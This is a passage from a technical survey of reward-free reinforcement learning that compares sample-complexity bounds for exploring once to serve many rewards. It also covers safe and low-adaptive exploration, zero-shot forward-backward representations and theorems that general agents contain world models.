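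| Possible next states | Worst error after 10,000 tries | Episodes for every reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 500 million |
| 5 | 0.008 | 1.25 billion |
| 100 | 0.04 | 25 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 250 billion |

An agent that does not know k cannot tell when it can stop exploring. RF-Express would continue until its bound for S outcomes was small enough, although it would have had enough data much earlier.

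### How hard an environment is to cover

Environments also differ in how easily an agent can get around them. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023), in *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning*, measure this for each environment separately. Suppose the agent needs cₕ(s, a) samples of each state and action at each step. If its policy visits that combination with probability μₕ(s, a), it needs about cₕ(s, a)/μₕ(s, a) episodes to collect them. The coverage complexity is

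φ⋆(c) = the smallest value, over all policies, of the largest ratio cₕ(s, a)/μₕ(s, a).

Any method that collects the samples with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)φ⋆(c) episodes on average, even if it is given the transitions.

In the earlier hall, turning left always leads to the left room, while turning right leads to the right room only one time in ten. Collecting one sample of each turn and each room takes 11 episodes on average, because the agent must turn right an average of ten times for each visit to the right room. But the agent needs less data on places it can rarely reach, since errors there matter less. If it needs only a tenth as many samples from the right room as from everywhere else, turning each way half the time is enough, and the coverage complexity falls to 2.

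Al-Marjani and colleagues' reward-free algorithm, Proportional Coverage Exploration (PCE), aims for this second kind of coverage. Without logarithms in the other quantities, its main term is

(SH⁴ + H³ log(1/δ)) × φ/ε²,

where φ is the coverage complexity of one such proportional sample, which was 2 in the hall. In general φ is at most SAH, which gives a worst-case bound of S²AH⁵/ε², or H² times the rate for RF-Express.

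In some environments φ is much smaller. If the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes next, all policies visit any given state equally often. The agent only has to divide its visits to each state among the actions, so φ = A. In the running example, the main term is then about 2.5 billion episodes, a hundredth of what RF-Express needs in the worst case. One factor of S remains because the next-state distributions can still have S entries.

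Coverage also becomes easier when every action scatters the agent widely. Al-Marjani and colleagues describe a family of environments where φ is at most S^α × AH, for any α between 0 and 1. With 1,000 states and α = ½, every action in this family spreads at least 97 per cent of its probability evenly over all the states, and φ is at most 32AH instead of 1,000AH. However, wide scattering makes next-state distributions hard to learn because each action has many possible outcomes. These distributions are easy to learn when each action has few outcomes, but some states may then be hard to reach.

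At realistic accuracies, these savings exist only in the main term of PCE's bound. The bound also has a burn-in term of S³A²H⁵(S + log(1/δ))/ε, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ episodes in the running example, or 200 million times the RF-Express bound. Al-Marjani and colleagues emphasize the limit of very small ε and δ, where only the log(1/δ) part of the main term matters and the extra S disappears. But that part exceeds the rest of the main term only if log(1/δ) is larger than SH, which in the example means a failure probability below 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰.

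The comparison with one reward is harder still, because a favourable environment can help the single-reward learner more. Al-Marjani and colleagues adapt their method to one reward in an algorithm, PRINCIPLE, that gradually stops covering policies that are clearly worse than the best, which a reward-free learner cannot do. In PRINCIPLE's bound, a policy whose value is 0.5 below the best needs only 1/2,500 of the data that an accuracy of ε = 0.01 would otherwise require.

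In a particular environment, the overhead can therefore be far larger than S. Suppose the agent first chooses between entering a room and entering the hardest environment for reward-free exploration, and the known reward is 1 per step in the room and 0 everywhere else. The agent then needs only a few tries to find the right action, however small ε is. Preparing for every reward still takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², so the ratio between the two grows without limit as ε shrinks.

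### When the best action is clearly better

The gap of an action is how much worse it is than the best action in the same state, V⋆ₕ(s) − Q⋆ₕ(s, a). In *Gap-Dependent Unsupervised Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2021) study an agent that knows a lower bound Δ on the gap of every suboptimal action, and this bound holds for every reward the agent might receive. Their example is an agent that learns Go without knowing whether the Chinese, Japanese or Korean rules will decide the winner. They argue that the gap is close to 1 under all three sets of rules if the opponent plays almost deterministically.

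Their algorithm, UCB-Clip, explores where its bonuses are largest, but it sets the main part of a bonus to zero once it falls below Δ/(2H). Without constants and logarithms, this takes H⁴/Δ² visits, or 40,000 with H = 10 and Δ = 0.5. By then the agent can tell the best action from the others, and it moves on. For one hidden reward, with transitions that stay the same at every step, the algorithm needs about

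SAH³/(Δε) + S²AH⁴/ε

episodes. Halving ε therefore doubles the exploration instead of quadrupling it.

Some dependence on 1/ε remains because some important states may be hard to reach. Suppose the agent can reach a state in only one episode out of 100, and choosing the wrong action there lowers the expected return from that state by 0.1. The mistake lowers the value of the agent's policy by 0.001. To find the right action, the agent needs on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 tries, which takes about 10,000 episodes. Wu and colleagues use this reasoning to derive a lower bound of SAH²/(Δε) episodes. With a simulator, about SAH⁴/Δ² queries are enough to find an exactly optimal policy, with no dependence on ε.

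The gap speeds up exploration in much the same way whether or not the agent sees the reward. Wu and colleagues contrast their lower bound with single-reward learning, where they report that a constant gap can remove the dependence on ε, apart from logarithms. However, the environments in their proof all share the same reward and differ only in their transitions, so the bound also applies to an agent that sees the reward. Many of the single-reward results they cite bound the total regret by a logarithm of the number of episodes K. Dividing this bound by K gives an average loss of ε after about 1/ε episodes, which is the same dependence on ε as in their lower bound.

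The second term of the upper bound, S²AH⁴/ε, does not depend on the gap Δ. It is larger than the first term unless Δ is below 1/(SH), which is 0.0001 in the running example. Wu and colleagues note that every algorithm they know of that builds a model of the transitions has a factor of S² in its lower-order term, and they suggest that algorithms without a model might avoid it.

To cover every reward whose gap is at least Δ, they multiply both terms by S:

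S²AH³/(Δε) + S³AH⁴/ε.

The ratio between the two upper bounds is still S, so knowing the gap reduces both bounds but not the overhead. No lower bound shows that this factor of S is necessary when there is a gap. At moderate accuracy, the new bound is also larger than the bound for the worst-case method of Zhang and colleagues. With Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, it is about 500 trillion episodes in the running example, compared with 25 billion for their method. It is smaller only when ε is below about 0.00001.

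The gap condition also excludes many rewards. Halving a reward halves all its gaps, so no positive Δ satisfies the condition for all bounded rewards. If the agent assumes a gap that is too large, the guarantee weakens by up to HΔ, which is 5 when H = 10 and Δ = 0.5.

Wu and colleagues ran one simulation, in a random environment with 10 states, 10 actions, 5 steps and a gap of 0.4. Over 50,000 episodes, UCB-Clip's error fell faster than a curve drawn at the worst-case rate. They used simplified bonuses with all constants and logarithms set to one, and they did not run a single-reward learner for comparison.

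### Experiments with several rewards

Russo and Vannella (2024), in *Multi-Reward Best Policy Identification*, ask how an agent should explore one particular environment to find the exact best policy for every reward on a known list. To derive a lower bound on the exploration needed, they model it as a game in which the agent chooses how often to visit each state and action, and an opponent picks a reward and a similar environment in which that reward has a different best policy. The harder it is to distinguish the two environments using the agent's data, the longer the agent has to explore. The bound depends on the reward whose best policy is hardest to identify under the best exploration policy, not on the sum over all rewards.

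This seems to remove both the factor of log M and the factor of S, but the theory describes only the limit in which the failure probability δ goes to zero. The stopping rule of their algorithm, MR-NaS, compares the evidence with a threshold of

log(1/δ) + (S − 1) × Σ log(e(1 + N(s, a)/(S − 1))),

where N(s, a) is the number of visits and the sum runs over all states and actions. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, the first term is 3 and the second is at least 10 million. The second term pays for knowing whole next-state distributions, and it vanishes from the theorem only because log(1/δ) eventually outgrows it.

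Russo and Vannella compared MR-NaS with three other methods in small environments that are hard to explore: RF-UCRL, the maximum-entropy method ID3AL, and MR-PSRL, which adapts a single-reward algorithm to several rewards. They report that MR-NaS identified the best policies efficiently and also did well on rewards outside its list, provided the list was diverse enough. They also built a deep-learning version for larger problems and compared it with three other exploration methods on tasks that included a radio network problem.

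*Adaptive Exploration for Multi-Reward Multi-Policy Evaluation* (Russo and Pacchiano, 2025) uses the same approach for a different task. The agent must estimate the value of each policy in a given list from every state, either for a set of known rewards or for all bounded rewards. How much data it needs depends on how far the value of a possible next state can be from the average over next states. If all next states have nearly the same value under every policy and reward in question, the agent needs no data. Otherwise, it should spend more time where the differences are large.

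MR-NaS was tested in four environments: Riverswim (in which the agent moves against a current), a forked version of Riverswim, DoubleChain and NArms. Each of the 30 runs used three policies drawn at random from those that are optimal for a reward given for a single state and action. The baselines were SF-NR and GVFExplorer, two earlier methods for evaluating several tasks, and two simple mixtures of the given policies with random actions. One mixture acted randomly a fixed 30 per cent of the time, while the other did so less often in states it had visited more. MR-NaS reached good accuracy in all four environments, while SF-NR and GVFExplorer had mixed results. GVFExplorer did worse where random actions rarely reach the reward, and it could not be used in the tests for all rewards.

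In those tests, Russo and Pacchiano measured the average error over rewards that are each nonzero in only one state. Such rewards are among the easiest to prepare for, as in the earlier example with 100 next states, so the experiments do not test the requirement that leads to the factor of S.

These experiments also do not measure the overhead, because none of the baselines explores for just one reward. The closest comparison is the corridor experiment of Kaufmann and colleagues, in which seeing the reward helped. But each move in a corridor has only two possible outcomes, so a large overhead would be surprising there.

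### Exploration that has to stay safe

Reward-free exploration normally lets the agent try anything. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a cost for each state and action, scaled so that the total cost of an episode is at most 1. In every episode, the agent must follow a policy whose expected total cost is at most a threshold τ. After exploration, it receives a reward together with a new cost and threshold, and must find a near-optimal policy whose expected total new cost is within the new threshold.

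The result requires that the agent know from the start a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, for some margin κ. Also, for every constraint the agent may face, some policy must stay below the threshold by a fixed margin. Huang and colleagues explain that without prior information, no agent could avoid violations, because it would not know which actions are costly.

The SWEET method begins with the baseline policy and small random deviations from it. Once it has estimated the baseline's cost accurately enough, it allows any policy whose estimated cost plus a bound on the estimation error stays below the threshold, with some room for random actions. Among these, it follows the policy with the highest model uncertainty, and it stops when that uncertainty is small.

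An agent can explore safely and still learn about unsafe policies by following them in some episodes and the baseline in the rest. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the baseline has an expected cost of 0.05. If the agent follows an arbitrary policy in one episode out of 19, chosen at random, and the baseline in the others, its expected cost is at most 18/19 × 0.05 + 1/19 × 1 = 0.1. It could therefore run RF-Express in a nineteenth of its episodes without ever violating the constraint. This would take 19 times as many episodes as running RF-Express alone, regardless of the number of states.

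Huang and colleagues claim that SWEET matches the best unconstrained methods up to constant factors, for both finite and low-rank MDPs. The calculation above makes it plausible that safety adds no factor of S. But an engineer would not call a constant factor of 19 "nearly no additional" exploration, and in the simple scheme this factor grows as the margin shrinks. With a baseline cost of 0.09, the agent could explore freely in only one episode out of 91.

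The constraint is also weaker than the word "safe" suggests, because it limits a policy's expected cost and not what happens in any one episode. If a crash costs 1 and the threshold is 0.01, the agent may follow a policy that crashes once in 100 episodes on average. Huang and colleagues give two applications, the power consumption of a mobile network and autonomous driving. Limiting only the average cost may be acceptable for the first, but not for the second. If the agent must never risk a crash, mixing no longer helps, and the agent cannot learn about places it can reach only by risking one.

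### Exploration with few policy updates

RF-Express can change its policy after every episode, but in practice each change may take considerable effort. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) mentions medical treatment policies, which need testing and ethical approval, and distributed systems such as fleets of vehicles, where every update takes a lot of computation. Some algorithms change their policies rarely but decide during exploration when to do so. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that such irregular changes can be hard to arrange, so it may be better to collect data in a few large batches.

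The algorithm LARFE, from *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (2022), prepares for every reward in 2H rounds, or 20 in the running example. It first explores one step of the episode at a time, because the agent cannot plan how to reach a state at step 5 until it knows roughly where the actions at step 4 lead. For each combination of state, action and step, it then uses this rough model to find a policy that visits the combination as often as possible, and runs these policies to collect the data. The agent still follows on the order of SAH different policies, or 100,000 in the example, so the small number of rounds helps little if an engineer has to approve each policy separately.

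According to Yin and colleagues, LARFE needs about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes. This is H² times the rate for RF-Express, so the example takes 25 trillion episodes instead of 250 billion. The extra H² may come from the proof, since the lower bounds they cite apply to the number of batches or policy changes, not episodes. For learners that keep their regret low on a single reward, these bounds require on the order of H/log T batches over T episodes. A single-reward learner can achieve near-optimal regret with about H + log log T batches, so preparing for every reward does not seem to require many more batches than learning for one.

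In linear MDPs, limiting the agent to few batches does not change the main term in the number of episodes. The method in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) needs H batches and about d²H⁵/ε² episodes, the same main term as for Wagenmaker and colleagues' method. An earlier method with few batches needed d³H⁵/(ε²ν²) episodes, where ν measures how easily the agent can reach every direction in feature space. Lowering ν from 1 to 0.01 multiplies that number by 10,000 but does not affect the newer bound.

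## What do the bounds imply for the cost of building a retargetable agent?

A retargetable agent can receive a new reward after training and pursue it without gathering more experience. In the worst case, preparing one for every reward takes about as many episodes as training S single-purpose agents separately, where S is the number of states. If the developer can list the likely rewards in advance, one shared exploration run takes far fewer episodes. These comparisons count only exploration and assume an agent that stores a table of estimated transition probabilities. The guarantees do not apply to neural networks trained to serve all rewards.

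### The break-even point

In the running example, which has 1,000 states, learning one reward takes 250 million episodes. A developer with M rewards can learn each one separately with fresh data, explore once for all M of them with the algorithm of Chen and Zhang, or explore once for every possible reward with RF-Express. The table gives the number of episodes, without constants and other logarithms.

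| Number of rewards | Separate runs | One run for the known list | One run for every reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 million | 250 million | 250 billion |
| 10 | 2.5 billion | 576 million | 250 billion |
| 100 | 25 billion | 1.2 billion | 250 billion |
| 1,000 | 250 billion | 1.7 billion | 250 billion |
| 10,000 | 2.5 trillion | 2.3 billion | 250 billion |

Separate runs for M rewards take M × SAH³/ε² episodes and the reward-free run takes S²AH³/ε², so they take the same number when M = S. At that point, a shared run for a known list of rewards needs about 145 times fewer episodes than either.

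The figure of 1,000 rewards is only a rough guide, because it ignores the failure probability δ. If all M policies have to be good at once, each separate run may fail with probability at most δ/M, which requires a number of episodes proportional to log(M/δ). In units of SAH³/ε², separate runs then take M log(M/δ) episodes and the reward-free run takes S + log(1/δ). With δ = 0.05, these are equal at about 128 rewards. But the table leaves out factors of about four billion for RF-Express and 44 million for the single-reward algorithm MVP, so a developer who relied on the proven guarantees would need many more rewards to break even.

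The break-even number equals the overhead, so it changes with the environment. It is about five rewards for a robot on a grid whose moves have at most five outcomes. In a linear MDP, ignoring powers of H, the reward-free run may break even by the second reward. But if the first reward is very easy to learn, the break-even number can be far above S.

### One task, a catalogue, or surprises

A developer with one task and a settled reward should explore for that reward alone. But if the designers keep revising the reward, each revision counts towards M, so a single task may involve many rewards. If the revisions only change the weights of ten known terms, preparing for all mixtures takes at most about ten times as many episodes as preparing for one reward. Compared with exploring for each version separately, this saves exploration from the eleventh version onwards, and the developer never needs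 the full reward-free run.

When the developer has a list of known rewards, the shared run is the best choice, even if the list is short. For ten rewards, it takes about a quarter of the episodes that separate runs would. The list doesn't have to be complete, because the developer can do a separate run for any reward that was left out. After a shared run for 1,000 rewards, the developer could add about 993 more this way before the total reached the 250 billion episodes of the reward-free run.

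A developer who doesn't know which tasks will come up, or even how many, faces a version of the ski rental problem, in which a skier must choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how many days they will ski. The usual solution is to rent until the rent paid equals the purchase price, and then buy. Similarly, the developer would learn the first 1,000 rewards separately and do the reward-free run when the next one arrives. This takes at most 500 billion episodes, twice what the developer would have needed with perfect foresight.

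A developer who expects at most 1,000 rewards but cannot yet write them down would benefit from a method that needs less exploration. For environments whose transitions may change from step to step, the published bound for UCBZero at ε = 0.2 is about 173 billion episodes for 1,000 hidden rewards, compared with 250 billion for RF-Express. But the error in UCBZero's proof leaves its figure unsupported, and the suggested repair raises it to about 173 trillion. The later bounds of Li and colleagues and of Ridel and Cohen have burn-in terms that alone exceed the RF-Express figure.

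### An investment or a burden

The theorems do not cover markets or deployed agents, so any economic conclusion is an inference from them. That inference also assumes that exploration is a large part of the total cost and that the environment is close to the worst case.

The bounds suggest that a retargetable agent needs the extra exploration only once, and that reusing the data over enough tasks makes up for it. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes reward-free exploration as an upfront budget spread across tasks. In the running example, the reward-free run averages 25 million episodes per task after 10,000 tasks, a tenth of what a single-purpose agent needs. A company could also copy the data and use it for many customers, in which case M is the total number of tasks across all customers.

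A developer who builds an agent for one task avoids the extra exploration that a general agent needs. A competitor with a single product could start selling after 250 million episodes, while the developer of the general agent was still exploring. The difference can be even larger if the known reward lets the competitor ignore most of the environment. If customers only ever want a few tasks, the developer of the general agent never recovers the cost of the extra exploration.

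The first inference is more convincing for an environment that stays in use for years, such as a warehouse whose robots get new jobs every week. The second is more convincing when each task comes with its own environment, because the theorems let one round of exploration serve many rewards but only in the environment explored. Data from one warehouse may not apply to the next. But both inferences compare the two columns of the table that require the most exploration. A developer needs the reward-free run only if future rewards could be almost any pattern over the states, and most commercial tasks are probably easier to foresee than that.

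### Costs that the bounds leave out

After exploration, the agent still has to compute a policy for each new reward. In the running example, working backwards through the estimated transitions takes S²AH multiplications, or 100 million, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. Jin and colleagues also allow natural policy gradient, which improves a policy in small steps. It needs 4H³ log A/ε² rounds, or about 230,000, and each round takes about as much computation as the entire backward calculation. Both methods become impossible when the number of states is astronomically large. Wang likewise counts only simulator queries and doesn't analyse how much memory or computation the policies need.

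Someone also has to state the reward correctly. The theorems bound the loss under the stated reward, which may differ from the one the designer intended. Suppose the stated reward is off by up to 0.05 at each step. Over ten steps, this can overstate one policy's value by 0.5 and understate another's by 0.5, so an agent that is 0.2-optimal for the stated reward may lose up to 1.2 under the intended one. A reward-free dataset makes such a mistake easier to correct, because the agent can replan for the corrected reward without exploring again.

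The bounds assume that the agent starts with no data, but many developers already have some, such as hospital records or driving logs. Steier calls the coverage of such data inherited, because the agent cannot improve it. If the records never include a treatment that the best policy would use, more records like them won't show how well it works. Data for a single reward need to cover only one good policy, while data for a retargetable agent must cover every policy that a later reward might require. Existing data can therefore replace most of the exploration for a single-purpose agent but still leave a retargetable agent with a lot to explore.

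Most large agents use neural networks instead of tables. Steier warns that applying the bounds for linear MDPs to arbitrary features from a deep network violates the bounds' assumptions and can create false confidence. Steier suggests checking the features by fitting value functions to data from random actions and testing them on fresh data. If the errors grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate. More exploration does not help when a network cannot represent the right values. An error of 0.05 at each step can add up to 0.5 over ten steps, which exceeds the target of ε = 0.2.

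### One representation for all rewards

Zero-shot reinforcement learning aims to train a neural network that responds immediately to any new reward. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excluding further training, explicit planning and substantial computation once the reward is known. The theorems on reward-free exploration allow unlimited planning after the reward is known, so they concern an easier task.

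Forward-backward (FB) representations are a prominent zero-shot method. They are based on the successor measure of a policy, which states how often the policy will later visit each state and action from a given starting point, with later visits counting less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's value, whatever the reward. The FB method trains two networks, F and B, whose outputs are lists of d numbers, so that the product ⟨F, B⟩ approximates these frequencies relative to the data. When a reward r arrives, the agent computes

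z = average of r(s, a) × B(s, a) over the data

and then always takes the action with the highest ⟨F(s, a, z), z⟩.

*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs a dimension d of at least SA, the number of state-action pairs. The successor measure of a policy is a matrix with SA independent rows, and a product of d-dimensional representations can have at most d independent rows. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions therefore requires at least 10,000 dimensions, and one with continuous states requires infinitely many.

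With a smaller d, the agent cannot distinguish between some rewards that require different policies. If d = 100, for example, z has only 100 numbers while a reward has 10,000, so some nonzero pattern k of positive and negative rewards gives z = 0. The rewards ½ + ck and ½ − ck, for a small number c, then produce the same z, and the agent follows the same policy for both. But whatever earns more under the first reward earns less under the second, so the best policy for one is the worst for the other. More data cannot fix this. Zheng and colleagues show that the errors in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

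Training can also fail even when d is large enough. The policy depends on F, and the target for F depends on the policy, so the usual proof that repeated updates converge does not apply. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether they do. In a deterministic environment with three states and three actions, the FB method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps, although the researchers had computed the exact targets for it. An agent that stores its transitions in a table could learn this environment by trying each action once in each state.

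Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler version that learns the successor measure of the policy that collected the data and then improves on that policy once. In the three-state environment, its errors fell below one in ten million. On simulated robot tasks, it raised the average score from 246 to 645 for a four-legged robot but lowered it from 400 to 379 for a walking one. However, one round of improvement may not reach the best policy.

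Both versions learn from a fixed dataset, whereas the reward-free theorems are mainly about how to collect one. If nobody opened a door while collecting the data, no representation learned from that data can include what is behind it. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) connect learning with data collection. They train several copies of F and send the agent where the copies' estimates of a policy's value differ most, much as RF-UCRL explores where its error bound is largest. In several simulated control tasks, this produced good policies with less data than other exploration methods, but it comes with no bound on the number of samples.

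### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask how much an agent must know about its environment to be competent at many goals. Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and acts without randomness.

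A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the charger and then the door, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is now a failure rate. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out every transition probability P to within

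√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An observer can estimate the probability that an action leads to a particular state from the agent's choices. Before taking the action N times, the agent must commit to reaching the state either at most k times or more than k times. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and N = 100. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 20 and "at most k" when k is 40, and it switches near k = 30. The observer tries every k to find where the agent switches, then divides that k by 100.

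An imperfect agent may switch at a different point, but only where the worse bet has at least 1 − δ times the chance of the better one. A standard tail inequality then keeps the switch within √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the expected count NP. Each try uses two sub-goals, taking the action and seeing where it leads, and the initial choice uses one more, so n = 2N + 1. Dividing the distance from NP by N gives the theorem's bound. In the example, the error is at most 0.046 for a perfect agent and 0.065 for one with a failure rate of one half.

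Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a model of its environment, even if its designers never gave it an explicit one. They also prove that this does not hold for agents that optimize only for the next step, since their choices can be optimal without revealing any transition probability. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered the transitions with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

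Later work relaxes the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that do not see the full state and to agents that act randomly, as long as the failure rate is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average over the bets, and bounds the average error of the recovered probabilities.

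Nayebi's bound is weak when actions have many possible outcomes. With 1,000 possible next states, the average transition probability is 0.001, so guessing zero for every probability gives an average error of 0.001. If the agent falls short of the best possible performance by an average of 1 per cent, Nayebi's bound on the error is at least 0.01, which is at least ten times the error from guessing zero.

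### Long goals and many rewards

The theorem of Richens and colleagues resembles the decoding argument in the lower bound for reward-free exploration. In both, an observer works out transition probabilities from an agent's policies, but the two proofs obtain them in different ways.

For a perfect agent, the error bound in Richens and colleagues' theorem is √(P(1 − P)/N), which is also the standard error of an estimate from N samples. An agent that is competent at goals with N tries of an action must therefore know the probabilities of its outcomes about as precisely as if it had estimated them from N samples. In the running example, the reward-free dataset contains about 25 million samples of each transition distribution. Goals would require similar precision only if they involved tens of millions of tries of the same action, but an episode has only ten steps. The reward-free lower bound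 holds even with short episodes because the agent must have good policies for a vast number of rewards.

The lower bound on episodes applies only to the hardest environments. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions, but it does not bound the number of episodes the agent needs. They write that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This is true of the knowledge required, but it does not imply that the agent has to collect 250 billion episodes itself, because it could get that knowledge from existing data or from its designers.

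The time limit matters too. In Richens and colleagues' setting, the agent has unlimited time to reach a remote state, so it has to know what happens there. With a fixed horizon, it can ignore any state it has almost no chance of reaching before the episode ends.

An agent with one task needs to retain far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about an environment if every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. With S states and A actions, this is exactly S log₂ A bits, because there are A^S deterministic policies and each is equally likely to be the best. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is about 3,322 bits, or 415 bytes. The transition table has 10 million entries, so it takes up 10 megabytes at one byte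 per entry.

Policies for a list of 1,000 rewards take up at most about 415 kilobytes. Once an agent has learned them, it can delete its transition table and still perform every task on the list. But it may fail on an unforeseen reward, because the policies need not contain information about the transitions that matter for that reward. Nayebi points out more generally that an agent need not represent distinctions that its goals never test.

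An agent prepared for every reward has to keep the transition table or equivalent information, though not necessarily as an explicit model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues shows that an observer can recover this information from the agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses it to plan. The information would also not be enough if the environment changed. For example, if a valve and a pressure gauge always change together, the transition probabilities may not show which one affects the other. An agent can pursue any goal without knowing this while the system stays the same, but it may fail if an engineer replaces the gauge.

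Real agents are usually competent at some goals and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that the true transitions cannot be recovered from such an agent's policy, because the same policy would count as competent on all the goals under a different model. It suggests that general agents tend to be near-optimal only at certain decisive transitions, such as a bottleneck that many routes share, and develops a way to certify their knowledge of those transitions alone. A neural agent that handles many new rewards well may therefore model some parts of its environment accurately and the rest poorly.
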